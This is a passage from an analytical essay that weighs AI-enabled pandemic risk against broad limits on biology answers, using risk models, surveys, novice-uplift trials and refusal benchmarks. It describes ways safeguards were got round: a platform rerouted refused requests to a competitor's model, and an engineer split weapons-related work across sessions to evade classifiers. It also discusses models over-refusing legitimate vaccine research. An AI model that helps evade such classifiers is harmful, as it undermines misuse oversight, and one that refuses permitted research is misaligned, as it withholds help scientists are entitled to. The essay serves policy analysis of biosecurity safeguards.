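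The scenario also assumes that twice as many people outside the biology group would try, on the reasoning that a better chance of success attracts more attempts. If R is held constant, the same central values give an epidemic probability of about 0.7% instead of 1.1%, so nearly half of the added risk depends on this assumption. One of the model's reviewers declined to raise R because it seemed too speculative, and two others raised the same point.

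In the third scenario, AI or another technology also helps an attacker identify a virus with pandemic potential. The number of capable people stays the same, but E rises from 20% to 30% and D rises from 2.5 million to 10 million, so most of the additional deaths come from deadlier epidemics rather than more frequent ones.

### Putting a price on the deaths

The difference between the first two scenarios is 12,000 deaths a year. Righetti converts these deaths to money using the value of a statistical life, the amount governments treat as worth spending to prevent one death. The US figure was about $7 million in 2020, or $8.75 million after inflation, which puts the difference at $105 billion, or roughly $100 billion, a year. This total leaves out illness, lost schooling and economic disruption, although Righetti separately estimates that economic losses would add about $0.57 million per death.

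An epidemic would kill people in many countries, most of them poorer than the United States, and Righetti accepts that lower values of life are defensible. At $3 million per death, a global estimate listed in the appendix, the same 12,000 deaths come to $36 billion. Comparisons of H with the cost of a limit should use the same value of life on both sides, since a higher value raises both the estimated harm from a pandemic and the estimated cost of delaying medical research.

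Righetti concludes that the AI scenario meets OpenAI's definition of "severe harm". The summary gives the threshold as $100 billion, but the definition is looser, covering "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The estimate of 12,000 expected deaths meets the first criterion. The $100 billion is too low for the second, and it is a monetary value placed on deaths, not economic damage. The definition also sets no minimum probability. Every epidemic in the model kills more than 10,000 people and would qualify whether its yearly probability is 1% or one in a million, so meeting OpenAI's threshold adds little to the estimate.

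Righetti concludes from these numbers that the baseline risk is well below other public health priorities, and that the risk with AI help warrants action "but not overreaction". Righetti recommends targeted safeguards that preserve AI's benefits for science and medicine.

### The eleven reviewers

Six subject experts and five superforecasters (forecasters with unusually accurate records) reviewed the model in March and April 2025. Righetti asked them to spend about five hours on it, giving their own range for each parameter and then an overall estimate, which did not have to match the formula's result. Their median probability of an epidemic was 0.1% a year without AI help (90% range 0.01–1%) and 0.6% with laboratory and operational coaching (0.1–3.3%). Their median estimate of deaths was 2,000 a year without help (100–68,000) and 8,000 with coaching (550–250,000). By these medians, coaching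 adds about 6,000 deaths a year, half of Righetti's figure.

The six experts, taken separately, saw a smaller effect, with their median rising only from 5,000 deaths a year to 7,000. Their median was 68,000 deaths a year if AI could also help with virus discovery. Six people are too few for us to rely much on the exact numbers, but the pattern suggests that H depends more on whether AI helps people find new viruses than on whether it helps them make known ones.

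The reviewers also disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. For several parameters, one reviewer's entire 90% range lay outside another's. The group's uncertainty spanned about a factor of ten for the number of potential attackers, a hundred for the chance of an epidemic and a thousand for expected deaths. The reviewers had read a draft of Righetti's reasoning and estimates before giving their own, which probably moved their answers closer to the model's.

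### The Forecasting Research Institute's surveys

In a larger study, participants estimated the overall probability without having to accept one model of an attack. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises this 2025 study, in which Bridget Williams and colleagues surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% had experience of both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and then how that chance would change under thirteen assumptions about what AI could do.

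The median expert gave a baseline of 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about what has gone wrong in laboratory experiments. The generalist forecasters gave similar answers. Most participants did not expect AI to reach that level until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had already reached it when the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio ran the test in April 2025.

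Taken literally, the experts' answers would then have put the risk at 1.5%. But people who thought the result was five years away may have been imagining a far more capable model than the one that achieved it. A later survey supports this reading. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists several months after o3 had passed the test. Their median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though the question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage with fewer deaths. Forecasters apparently did not think the test result had increased the danger fivefold.

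Parry and colleagues then showed the participants the results of a laboratory trial in which AI had given novices no significant advantage. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them, and the median fell to 0.2%. The participants also gave a median estimate of 0.7% for a hypothetical trial of newer models in which a quarter of novices with AI succeeded, against 5% of those with only the internet. The actual trial used models from the summer of 2025, which are well behind today's, so a new trial could easily change the lower estimate.

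In the 2025 survey, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a living virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if developers also protected frontier models against jailbreaks and did not release them for public download, and if the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. By that estimate, the measures would remove about nine tenths of the added risk. This is encouraging about safeguards in general but gives little support to broad limits on biology. The experts judged the measures as a package, so DNA screening may account for much of the reduction, and they were not asked whether a model should also refuse textbook questions.

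The baselines of 0.3% and 0.15% look close but measure different events. The institute's figure includes laboratory accidents and attackers of every kind, which makes it higher, and excludes epidemics with fewer than 100,000 deaths, which makes it lower. Righetti also used the 2025 survey as one source for several parameters, and chose the five superforecaster reviewers on the institute's advice after they had answered the survey well. Righetti did not know the survey's overall baseline when estimating the model's, but because the two exercises share evidence and people, their agreement is weaker confirmation than two separate studies would provide.

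### Attackers and agents outside the model

Righetti's model leaves out states, terrorist organisations and any group of more than five people. It also leaves out biological agents that do not spread between people, so Righetti suggests treating the result as a lower bound on the total biological risk from an AI system that reaches the same thresholds.

Leaving non-transmissible agents out of the estimate probably makes little difference for lone attackers. Biological attacks killed nine people between 1970 and 2019, by one count that Righetti cites. Adding 1,000 expected deaths a year would take ten attacks a year that each killed 100 people, and governments would probably respond after the first few. Bacteria weaponised on an industrial scale could kill as many people as a pandemic, but Righetti thinks only an organisation with considerable resources could manage it.

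Leaving out organised groups matters more for judging Anthropic's limits, because Anthropic aimed Fable 5's broad biology classifiers mainly at well-resourced teams. Righetti's lone attacker is closer to the threat that the older, narrow classifiers already covered. Righetti cites several assessments that moderately resourced groups can probably already make dangerous viruses. If so, AI would add less to what these groups can do with known agents, but it would still be unclear how much AI could help them create something new. The figures above therefore cannot confirm or refute Anthropic's main reason for the broad limit.

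Other omissions make the estimates too high. The AI scenarios assume no safeguards, so they do not describe the risk from a model that already refuses requests for hazardous detail. They also leave out faster vaccines and earlier outbreak detection from AI, either of which would reduce D.

### Would anyone try?

Sceptics of these estimates usually focus on R. Most terrorists want attention for a cause, which they can get with far less effort using bombs or guns. An epidemic would also kill people on the attacker's own side. Al-Qaeda and ISIS had their scientists work on chemical weapons and agents that do not spread between people. Lone attackers tend to choose simple plots, and no terrorist has succeeded with a transmissible agent. One reviewer remarked that most people who have attempted bioterrorism were not trying to kill 10,000 people.

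This objection is powerful because every other parameter is multiplied by R. If nobody wants to use an AI model for pandemic-class misuse, the model adds no deaths, however good a tutor it is. If R is ten times too high for every group, the estimate falls from 12,000 added deaths to about 1,200. Dropping the assumption that AI would double the number of attempts lowers it further, to roughly 650.

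The main reply is that attempts have been rare partly because people seldom try what they expect to fail at, so the low rate in the past is a poor guide to a future in which success is easier. Some people do want to cause mass death. Experts whom Righetti interviewed named the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and the American bomber Ted Kaczynski as attackers who might have pursued viruses if modern biology had been more accessible to them. A person acting alone also has fewer allies to protect. Public records also miss some attempts. For one toxin, some experts believed that the number of people in the United States who set out to use it was more than 30 times the number of public incidents.

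Both arguments have merit, but the model already includes much of the sceptical one, because it assumes that only one STEM graduate in 33 million would try in a given year. Both sides accept that the motive is extremely rare, as the sceptics' evidence shows, but a handful of cases over several decades are too few to show whether it is present in one person in 30 million or one in 300 million. Righetti's 90% range for R among STEM graduates runs from 0.003 to 0.3 per million, so a rate ten times lower than the central value is at the bottom of that range. Without better evidence, which intelligence agencies may have but the public does not, the argument about intent is a good reason to consider a much lower H but not to set H at zero.

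The two sides disagree most about what would happen if AI made an attack easier. In the model, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only the laboratory success rate of STEM graduates rises, to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their R rises, to one per million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000. So a sceptic who is right about today's attackers could still be badly wrong about H if publicity about AI and bioweapons persuaded more people to attempt an attack.

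### A value for H

H excludes the baseline of 2,000 deaths a year. For AI that coaches laboratory and operational work, the medians imply an H of about 12,000 using Righetti's figures, 6,000 using those of all eleven reviewers, and 2,000 using those of the six experts. Virus discovery would raise Righetti's figure to about 50,000, while someone sceptical about intent could reasonably use a value below 1,000. These values apply only to an AI model that has crossed the thresholds and answers everything.

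The Forecasting Research Institute's survey gives a rough check. Raising the annual chance of an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people from 0.3% to 1.5% adds at least 1,200 expected deaths a year. If such an epidemic killed 2.5 million people on average, the same increase would add 30,000 a year.

None of these values of H is small enough to settle the question. The limit in the earlier hypothetical example prevented one hundredth of H, which would be 120 deaths a year if H is 12,000 and six or seven if H is 650. Those figures assume that general knowledge accounts for a tenth of the harm. The scenarios used to estimate H don't directly support that share, because in them AI adds danger through laboratory coaching, attack planning and the discovery of new viruses.

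## Judging how much general knowledge adds to the risk

The scenarios behind H assume a model that explains, searches, coaches and troubleshoots without restriction. The factor g is the share of that added harm that would disappear if the model stopped explaining ordinary biology but still gave every other kind of help. The factor u accounts for whether people could find the explanation elsewhere.

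A model can help a would-be attacker in four ways. It can explain background, such as how viruses evade the immune system. It can find scattered papers and combine their findings. It can troubleshoot laboratory work, for instance by suggesting why cells in a dish keep dying. And it can supply hazardous detail. The background is clearly general knowledge, and so is some of the ordinary research literature. Troubleshooting is closer to the help a laboratory supervisor gives.

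Nobody appears to have measured g directly. Most of the evidence that AI adds to biological risk comes from tests of troubleshooting and planning, so estimates of g have to come from experiments designed to measure other things.

### What the benchmarks test

The best-known evidence comes from the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory troubleshooting. An answer counts as correct only if it identifies every true statement in a list of four to ten. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. The virologists averaged 22%, while Anthropic reports 58% for Claude Mythos 5.1.

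The virologists already knew the textbook material, and they had 15 to 30 minutes per question to consult anything except AI models and colleagues. A lack of general knowledge therefore explains little of their shortfall, and the models' advantage on these questions must come mostly from practical troubleshooting. The test is good evidence that models can troubleshoot, but it does not show that a novice could use that help or that textbook answers are dangerous.

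Newer benchmarks test whether models can do the work themselves. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), leading models matched or exceeded experts on tasks that combine biology with programming. OpenAI's o4-mini also wrote and ran instructions that got a laboratory robot to join pieces of DNA. Such progress raises H, but it probably lowers g, because users need to understand less when a model does more of the work.

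### Novices at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave biology novices difficult problems to solve at a computer, some of which took up to 13 hours. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between the internet alone and the internet plus AI. Another 47, who had STEM backgrounds and could program, typically did one long task each, with or without AI. Participants with AI access used models from 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

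Across all the tasks, AI raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, which is about three and a half times as high. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. The table gives average scores on four of the tasks, with expert scores where available.

| Task | Novices, internet only | Novices with AI | Experts, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.051 | 0.277 | 0.222 |
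| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.104 | 0.413 | 0.310 |
| DNA design by programming | 0.167 | 0.778 | – |
| Long virology task, key paper supplied | 0.582 | 0.534 | – |

The novices had far more time than the experts, so comparing the two overstates the novices' ability. Comparing the two groups of novices is fairer, and it shows a large gain from AI help as a whole.

The last row is the most informative about g. For that task, the researchers gave every participant the published paper that described the relevant method. AI gave no advantage, and Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because participants only had to interpret the paper, not find it. If they are right, AI helped on the other tasks mainly by finding and combining information, and did little to help novices understand a text they already had. But the evidence is weak, because it comes from one task, the researchers accidentally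 left out part of the instructions, and the models sometimes refused to help. Participants may also have found good explanations online, which would suggest a low u rather than a low g.

The novices' own opinions suggest the opposite. When asked which kind of help was most useful, 35% chose conceptual explanation, 25% chose finding information and only 12% chose detecting errors. But when Zhang and colleagues used an AI system to classify the written answers, they found that access to AI increased the correction of major errors by 37 percentage points, though the uncertainty range was wide (6 to 67 points). Access made no significant difference to how often participants explained things for themselves.

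Novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better, and the models working alone often outperformed the novices they were helping. So on these tasks, people could benefit from an answer without understanding it. Withholding background explanations would not stop someone from copying a correct solution to a dangerous problem.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of laboratory work. Righetti, whose model produced the main estimate of H, is one of the paper's senior authors, and Parry and colleagues showed the trial's results to their forecasters.

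The team recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet plus the leading models of summer 2025, with safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, each person worked alone on five tasks that imitate the stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus common in gene therapy. Staff gave safety training but no technical instruction. The researchers registered in advance that their main measure of success would be completing the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

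Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three, a difference well within chance. AI users did better on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in cell culture, where 68.8% of AI users succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a gap just short of statistical significance. AI users also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. The team divided the work into 22 smaller steps, and AI users had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times.

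The trial was too small to rule out a meaningful effect. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It showed no sign of the ten-point gain that Righetti's AI scenario assumes. The result is good evidence against a huge effect from those models, but weak evidence against a moderate effect.

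A result near zero lowers H more than g. If AI help of every kind added almost nothing, general knowledge could account for little added harm. The stages where the novices gained or got stuck are more informative. AI helped them start tasks and move through the early stages, where an explanation of the basics would be most useful. It helped much less with assembling DNA, because the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. AI users submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the other group but were no more likely to request the right ones. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video shows a technique that text can only describe.

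Some of the results also weaken the common view that a lack of practical skill stops novices. More than half of the internet-only group succeeded at cell culture, which the researchers had expected to be hard to learn without a mentor. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 pilot with only eight people, in which everyone did surprisingly well on basic laboratory tasks, with or without Claude. These results make the threat from novices somewhat more credible, but they do not make AI explanations look more important, because many of the people who succeeded had none.

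### Trials with 2026 models

The models in both large studies are now well over a year old, and later trials have mostly tested written plans instead of laboratory work. AI was already most helpful with written plans. In Anthropic's 2025 trials, people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, and those using Claude 4 models without safeguards scored much higher than those with only the internet. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, also suggests that AI may help far more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work.

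In April 2026, Anthropic reported a trial in which people wrote virology protocols with Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Section 2*, an online digest of the results, the best-equipped group scored about two and a half times as high as the control group. Protocols written with Mythos Preview still contained an average of 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for an earlier Claude model. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that the AI company Reflection ran in November on its own model, Beam. The trial compared how well novices could plan with Beam and with Kimi K3, another AI model, and found no statistically significant difference. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

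None of these trials separates the effect of explanation from the effects of other kinds of help. A person who writes a better protocol may have learned more virology, found better papers or copied a better answer.

Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1, in which experts rated the model's help from 0 to 4, come a little closer to measuring how much general knowledge adds to the risk. A score of 0 means nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search, and 1 means a basic synthesis of published work. The biology experts' median rating was 2, which means specific information that saves an expert time and fills gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. Textbook help counts as no uplift on this scale, so the ratings are evidence of danger from more advanced help.

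The "neighbouring fields" part is complicated because even experts are beginners outside their own specialty. In another of Anthropic's exercises, teams of biologists and AI specialists had 16 hours to plan how to make a crop resistant to an engineered disease. Graders could not reliably tell the work of teams with plant disease specialists from that of teams with general microbiologists, and the best general team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. So a model can give a capable team knowledge that is ordinary in a field other than its own. However, the exercise required a full research strategy, which demands much more than a textbook answer.

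Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare specialists whom a team would need to develop a new weapon, citing the model's poor strategic judgement, few original ideas and mistakes that only an expert would notice. Outside reviewers agreed but criticised the evidence, arguing that it depends too much on the subjective opinions of a small group, possibly fewer than ten experts. Only three people rated the model's help with chemical weapons. Two thought it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it a 0. The reviewers also noted that Anthropic had let outsiders test the model for other dangers before release but had disclosed no such test for biology.

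The criticism is fair, so Anthropic could be overestimating or underestimating how much the model helps a skilled team. Such an error would change H far more than g. If Mythos 5.1 can replace a world-class specialist, that is a strong reason to restrict specialist work but only a weak reason to restrict introductory virology.

### The users Anthropic has caught

Trials test what people could do with a model, and developers can also observe what some users try to do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which people used Claude for biology that could support weapons development. The users were working scientists in places where Anthropic does not offer its service, and Anthropic does not assert that any of them intended harm. It banned the accounts when it found them, but its classifiers had blocked the work in only some cases.

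In the first case, a classifier blocked a request involving a grant application for research that would make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity better. The request came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists, and the platform's developer built a way to send refused requests to a competitor's model. In the second, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about adapting bird flu to mammals. The classifiers kept this researcher on Anthropic's weakest models, and Anthropic judged their help to be mainly clerical.

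The classifiers did not stop the third user. Claude Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application for this user in about an hour. The application was about how a family of poxviruses evades the immune system, and its stated aim was to weaken the virus. The last two cases involved toxins and venoms, which cannot cause a pandemic, and the classifiers allowed most of that work by design.

These users wanted help with drafting, data analysis and experimental design. They already understood virology, so a refusal to explain how viruses evade immunity would hardly have hindered them. The poxvirus case is the hardest for critics of broad limits to answer, because it shares a subject with the student's question and a classifier covering all of virology would probably have caught it. But according to Anthropic, blocked requests to Fable 5 fall back to Opus 5, the model that drafted the application.

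Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts. It describes most as ordinary civilian science and says some have notable dual-use potential, but it doesn't say how many do.

Intent is unclear even in the five published cases. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar interviewed in *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026), said that the pathogens involved are current public health threats, so studying them is not suspicious in itself. Hidden identities could indicate a secret programme, or scientists who want the best tools available. Anthropic replies that a scientist's good intentions do not settle the matter, since most of the thousands of researchers in the Soviet biological weapons programme believed their work was basic or defensive.

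The known cases involve people whom a limit on general knowledge would hardly affect, but these cases are not a fair sample of dangerous users. A novice starting to plan an attack would ask the same questions as a student, so Anthropic would have little reason to investigate. Although the cases are good evidence that trained scientists seek advanced help, they provide almost no evidence about how many novices seek basic help.

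### Whether understanding is the bottleneck

People who defend broad limits can argue that a novice has to understand the subject before other help is useful. Hong and colleagues suggest that their participants may have known too little to recognise a wrong answer or ask a good follow-up question. Anthropic's testers similarly noticed that people who knew enough to challenge Mythos 5.1 caught its mistakes, while others carried them forward. If so, a model that first teaches someone virology makes all its later help more useful, and g could be much larger than the content of any single explanation suggests.

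Individually harmless pieces of information might also become dangerous when combined. Anthropic's September account describes engineers who used Claude to develop missile and drone software and split the work across many sessions, so that no one session revealed its purpose. A classifier that judges each biology question separately could miss the same tactic.

The argument that general knowledge multiplies the value of expert help is the better of the two, but it depends on the novice also getting that help. A model that explains virology but refuses to troubleshoot dangerous work or supply hazardous detail gives the novice only a better education. The argument is therefore strongest when the narrow safeguards are easy to get round. The missile engineers are also a poor parallel for the student, because they already had the expertise and the hardware, and the pieces they asked for were working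 software.

Opponents of broad limits usually reply that laboratory skill, materials and intent are the real obstacles. Only about 6% of the participants in Hong and colleagues' study completed the core tasks, even though they were given equipment and paid to attend for eight weeks. Real attackers would also have to obtain materials and avoid the police. But H already accounts for much of this. Someone who would fail for lack of materials whatever a model told them adds nothing to H, so counting that obstacle again in g would understate the risk. Counting intent in g would do the same, because Righetti's R already covers it.

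The value of g depends on the people who would fail without AI but succeed with it, and on which kind of help makes the difference for them. The evidence suggests that troubleshooting and ready-made answers help them more than explanation does. Virologists who know the textbooks still score far below the models on practical problems, novices gain most visibly from having their errors corrected, and those who defer to a model do better than those who rely on their own judgement. This evidence is indirect and comes mostly from 2025 models, so it justifies a low g but not a g of zero.

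### A range for g

The backgrounds of the added attackers give a rough range for g. On Righetti's central values, about 12% of the attack probability that AI coaching adds comes from biologists with doctorates, 67% from STEM graduates and 20% from everyone else. The biologists don't need textbook explanations. If everyone without a STEM degree and one in ten of the STEM graduates would fail without such explanations, g is about 0.27. If only one in ten of the people without STEM degrees would fail without them, and nobody else would, g is about 0.02.

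The novices' ratings in Zhang and colleagues' study give a similar upper estimate for g. If explanation accounted for 35% of the benefit to everyone except the biologists, g would be about 0.3. This estimate is probably too high, because people rated explanation as more useful than the measured results suggest.

A defensible range for g is therefore 0.02 to 0.3, and the evidence for troubleshooting and ready-made answers makes 0.05 a reasonable working value. If H is 12,000 deaths a year, general knowledge would account for about 600 of them, with a range of 240 to 3,600, before allowing for other sources or for people who get round the limit. These figures apply only to explanation. If a limit also stops the model from finding and combining ordinary research papers, the same ratings would put the upper end of g at about 0.5. For the well-resourced teams that most worry Anthropic, which Righetti's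 model leaves out, g for textbook explanation is probably close to zero.

A better-designed trial could narrow this range considerably. Researchers would give all participants internet access and harmless stand-in tasks, and randomly assign them to four versions of the same model. The first would refuse all virology, the second would only explain textbook virology, the third would troubleshoot and find papers without explaining, and the fourth would do everything. The difference in performance between the third and fourth groups, divided by the total gain from AI, would estimate g, though it would be slightly too low because participants could look up some of the missing explanations. If explanations make other help more useful, removing them from the full model would lower performance more than adding them to the most restricted model would raise it.

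Progress through individual steps, or scores on written plans, would be a better measure of success than completing a whole laboratory project, because a trial would need far fewer people. At completion rates as low as those Hong and colleagues saw, detecting a rise from 5% to 6% would take roughly 8,000 people in each group. Large trials of written plans are practical. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes one with 527 teams of non-experts in three groups, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A cheaper first step would be to sort Hong and colleagues' existing chat logs into the four kinds of help and check which kind came before progress in the laboratory.

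## Checking whether the knowledge is available elsewhere

At the working value of g, textbook explanation accounts for about 600 of the deaths an unrestricted model would add each year. One developer's limit can prevent fewer of these deaths if people refused by its model can get the same help elsewhere (counterfactual availability). The value of u is therefore based on a comparison with the best alternative a refused person would actually find.

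### Books, papers and search engines

The answer to the student's question about immune evasion is in any immunology textbook, and models learned most of their general biology from books and papers. A refusal doesn't keep this knowledge from someone who can find the right page and understand it.

Laboratory troubleshooting is harder to look up because specialists seldom write it down. The questions in the Virology Capabilities Test are meant to have no answers on the internet, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. *AIs are expert-level at many virology skills* reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the test, about twice the average of virologists who could search the web. A search engine is therefore a poor substitute for a model when an experiment fails.

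The evidence of a similar gap for explanation is much weaker. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices gained nothing from AI on the task where they already had the key paper. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, novices rated YouTube above any single model.

### Rival closed models

Someone who prefers a conversation to a textbook can use another company's chatbot. Most of the models in the BioTIER tests answered more than 98% of the benign prompts, so a student whom Claude refused could probably get the explanation from ChatGPT or Gemini within a minute.

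Rival models are stricter about hazardous detail, but they still answer many requests for it. Marshall and colleagues pooled the answers of the four leading closed models that they retested in July 2026. At least one of the four answered about 60% of the hazardous prompts, and Claude Opus 4.8 contributed nothing to that total. Someone refused by Claude could therefore have got an answer to more than half of these prompts from GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Grok 4.20, though the test did not check whether the answers were right. At least one platform automatically reroutes prompts to a competitor's model when Claude refuses them.

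Legitimate researchers also switch to less restrictive models. One scientist, responding to a Nigerian government call for Lassa fever vaccines, asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek how the genetic diversity of local strains should guide a vaccine's design. ChatGPT and Claude treated parts of the request as sensitive and limited their answers. DeepSeek gave much more help, and the scientist now has candidate vaccine components to test in the laboratory. The scientist supports safeguards but asked whether these had reduced any risk or only sent a user to another system.

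This is a single case, and nobody has reported whether DeepSeek's suggestions work. But the request was well beyond textbook level, so the case suggests that u can be low even for some research help, at least for a trained scientist.

### Open-weight models

DeepSeek also publishes open-weight models, and one of them, DeepSeek-V3.1, answered 379 of the 398 hazardous prompts in Marshall and colleagues' tests. Adding five more models raised the total only to 388, so a user would gain little by trying other models. All 52 models consistently refused only ten of the prompts.

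Some newer open-weight models refuse more. Reflection ran the same prompts on 13 open-weight models for its November *Beam Model Technical Report*. Muse Glimmer refused 77.1% of the hazardous prompts, Reflection's own Beam refused 64.6%, and GPT-OSS-120B refused 61.3%. The other ten refused 35.9% or less. All 13 answered at least 97% of the benign prompts.

Part of this apparent improvement comes from how Reflection ran the test. GPT-OSS-120B was the strictest open-weight model in Marshall and colleagues' tests, at 47.1%, and a downloaded model does not become stricter by itself. The two teams used different settings and AI graders, so a gap of 10 or 15 points between their results means little.

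In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese open-weight model, answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. CAISI adds that people who host an open-weight model can remove its refusals, so the results show only how easy it is to misuse the model through prompting.

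### How far open models trail in biology

A permissive model is a good substitute only if it is also capable. SecureBio says closed models are about four months ahead of open ones. That figure appears to come from Epoch AI, which found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its index of general capability. The lag is about as large as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The index does not measure biology specifically, and the blog post *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026) cautions that the four-month figure relies on a generous definition of catching up.

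Other methods mostly give longer lags. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from the previous December, a lag of six months. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 4–6 months on public benchmarks but 8–10 months on private ones, which developers cannot practise on. In cybersecurity, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured a lag of 4–7 months, down from 6–10 months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists a later estimate, from October 2026, of 6–7 months.

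Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how many months open-weight models lag behind closed ones in biology, but test scores allow a rough comparison. SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and Reflection ran three of the same tests on open-weight models for its November report.

| Test | GPT-5.5, April | Best open-weight model, November | Score that beats a typical expert |
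|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (routine laboratory work) | 56.2% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) | 33% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (work with high-concern pathogens) | 64.7% | 61.0% (Beam) | 31% |
| World-Class Biology (rare expert knowledge) | 53.2% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) | 14% |

Within seven months, open-weight models had overtaken GPT-5.5 on routine laboratory biology and come close on pathogen work, but they still trailed it on the rarest expertise. Different teams ran the tests, so differences of a few points are not reliable. The current gap is also larger than the table shows, because OpenAI has since released GPT-6 models.

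A more recent comparison shows a clearer lead for closed models on research tasks. *BioStudyBench* (2026) tested eight models on 25 tasks based on biomedical studies published after the models' training data ended. With data and tools, closed models passed 89% of the tasks on average and open-weight models passed 70%. Without them, the averages were 40% and 26%. The best open-weight model, GLM 5.3, still beat one of the four closed models.

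Four months is therefore a plausible estimate of the lag for ordinary laboratory biology, but probably an underestimate for frontier research. The lag hardly matters for textbook biology. Even the weakest of Reflection's 13 models scored 43.2% on the molecular biology test, well above a typical specialist's score, and explaining immune evasion is much easier than answering those questions.

### The objection that limits only move users

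Critics of limits conclude that if one company's model refuses to answer, people will learn the same things elsewhere. SecureBio, which wants strong safeguards, concedes that the most robust ones "offer little practical security" while capable, permissive open-weight models are free. In the test, this argument amounts to setting u near zero, which makes the whole left side nearly zero.

Reflection used the same reasoning to justify releasing Beam. It asked whether the model added risk beyond what comparable open-weight models already posed, and judged the added risk immaterial, even though Beam scored highest of the 13 models on the pathogen test. The lead was tiny, so the judgement is defensible for that one release. But if every developer compares its model only with existing ones, each can raise the risk slightly without any of them finding that it added a material amount. The objection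 describes the effect of a single developer's choice fairly well, but it is a poor guide to what developers should do together.

Defenders of limits often answer that a model is more useful than a library because it acts as a patient tutor. The virology scores support this when the alternative is a book or a search engine, but not when it is another model, which is also a patient tutor. Defenders would have to show that closed models teach novices much better than open ones do, and there is little evidence either way. In Reflection's small trial, 17 of 20 people without scientific training scored zero after five hours of planning with one of two open-weight models, but no group used a closed model.

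Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, dispute the idea that written instructions are useless without hands-on experience. Their case study is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. The case makes written instructions look more dangerous, which raises H. But he built the bomb years before chatbots existed, so the case also suggests that a determined person can manage without an AI tutor, which lowers u.

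A better argument for withholding is friction, which can matter even when the same information is available elsewhere, as long as it is harder to reach there. The least capable attackers may give up at the first obstacle, and they are also the people whose abilities AI could increase most. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine a year, yet biological attacks are extremely rare. The danger depends on whether AI gives similar abilities to people more like the average mass shooter.

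Righetti's model gives a rough estimate of how many would-be attackers would give up if a refusal made them look for another model. It assumes that half drop out whenever the required effort doubles, so the number who remain is inversely proportional to the effort. If a project takes a month of full-time work, or about 160 hours, and finding another model adds an hour, about 0.6% give up. Adding half a working day raises that to about 2%, and adding a full day raises it to about 5%. Marshall and colleagues note that switching takes no technical skill beyond knowing which models exist, so finding one that will answer a textbook question probably takes less than an hour.

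Refusals can also backfire by driving a person to a model on a private computer. The developer then can't see the person's later requests, which might have revealed a worrying pattern and led it to ban the account.

### The value of delay

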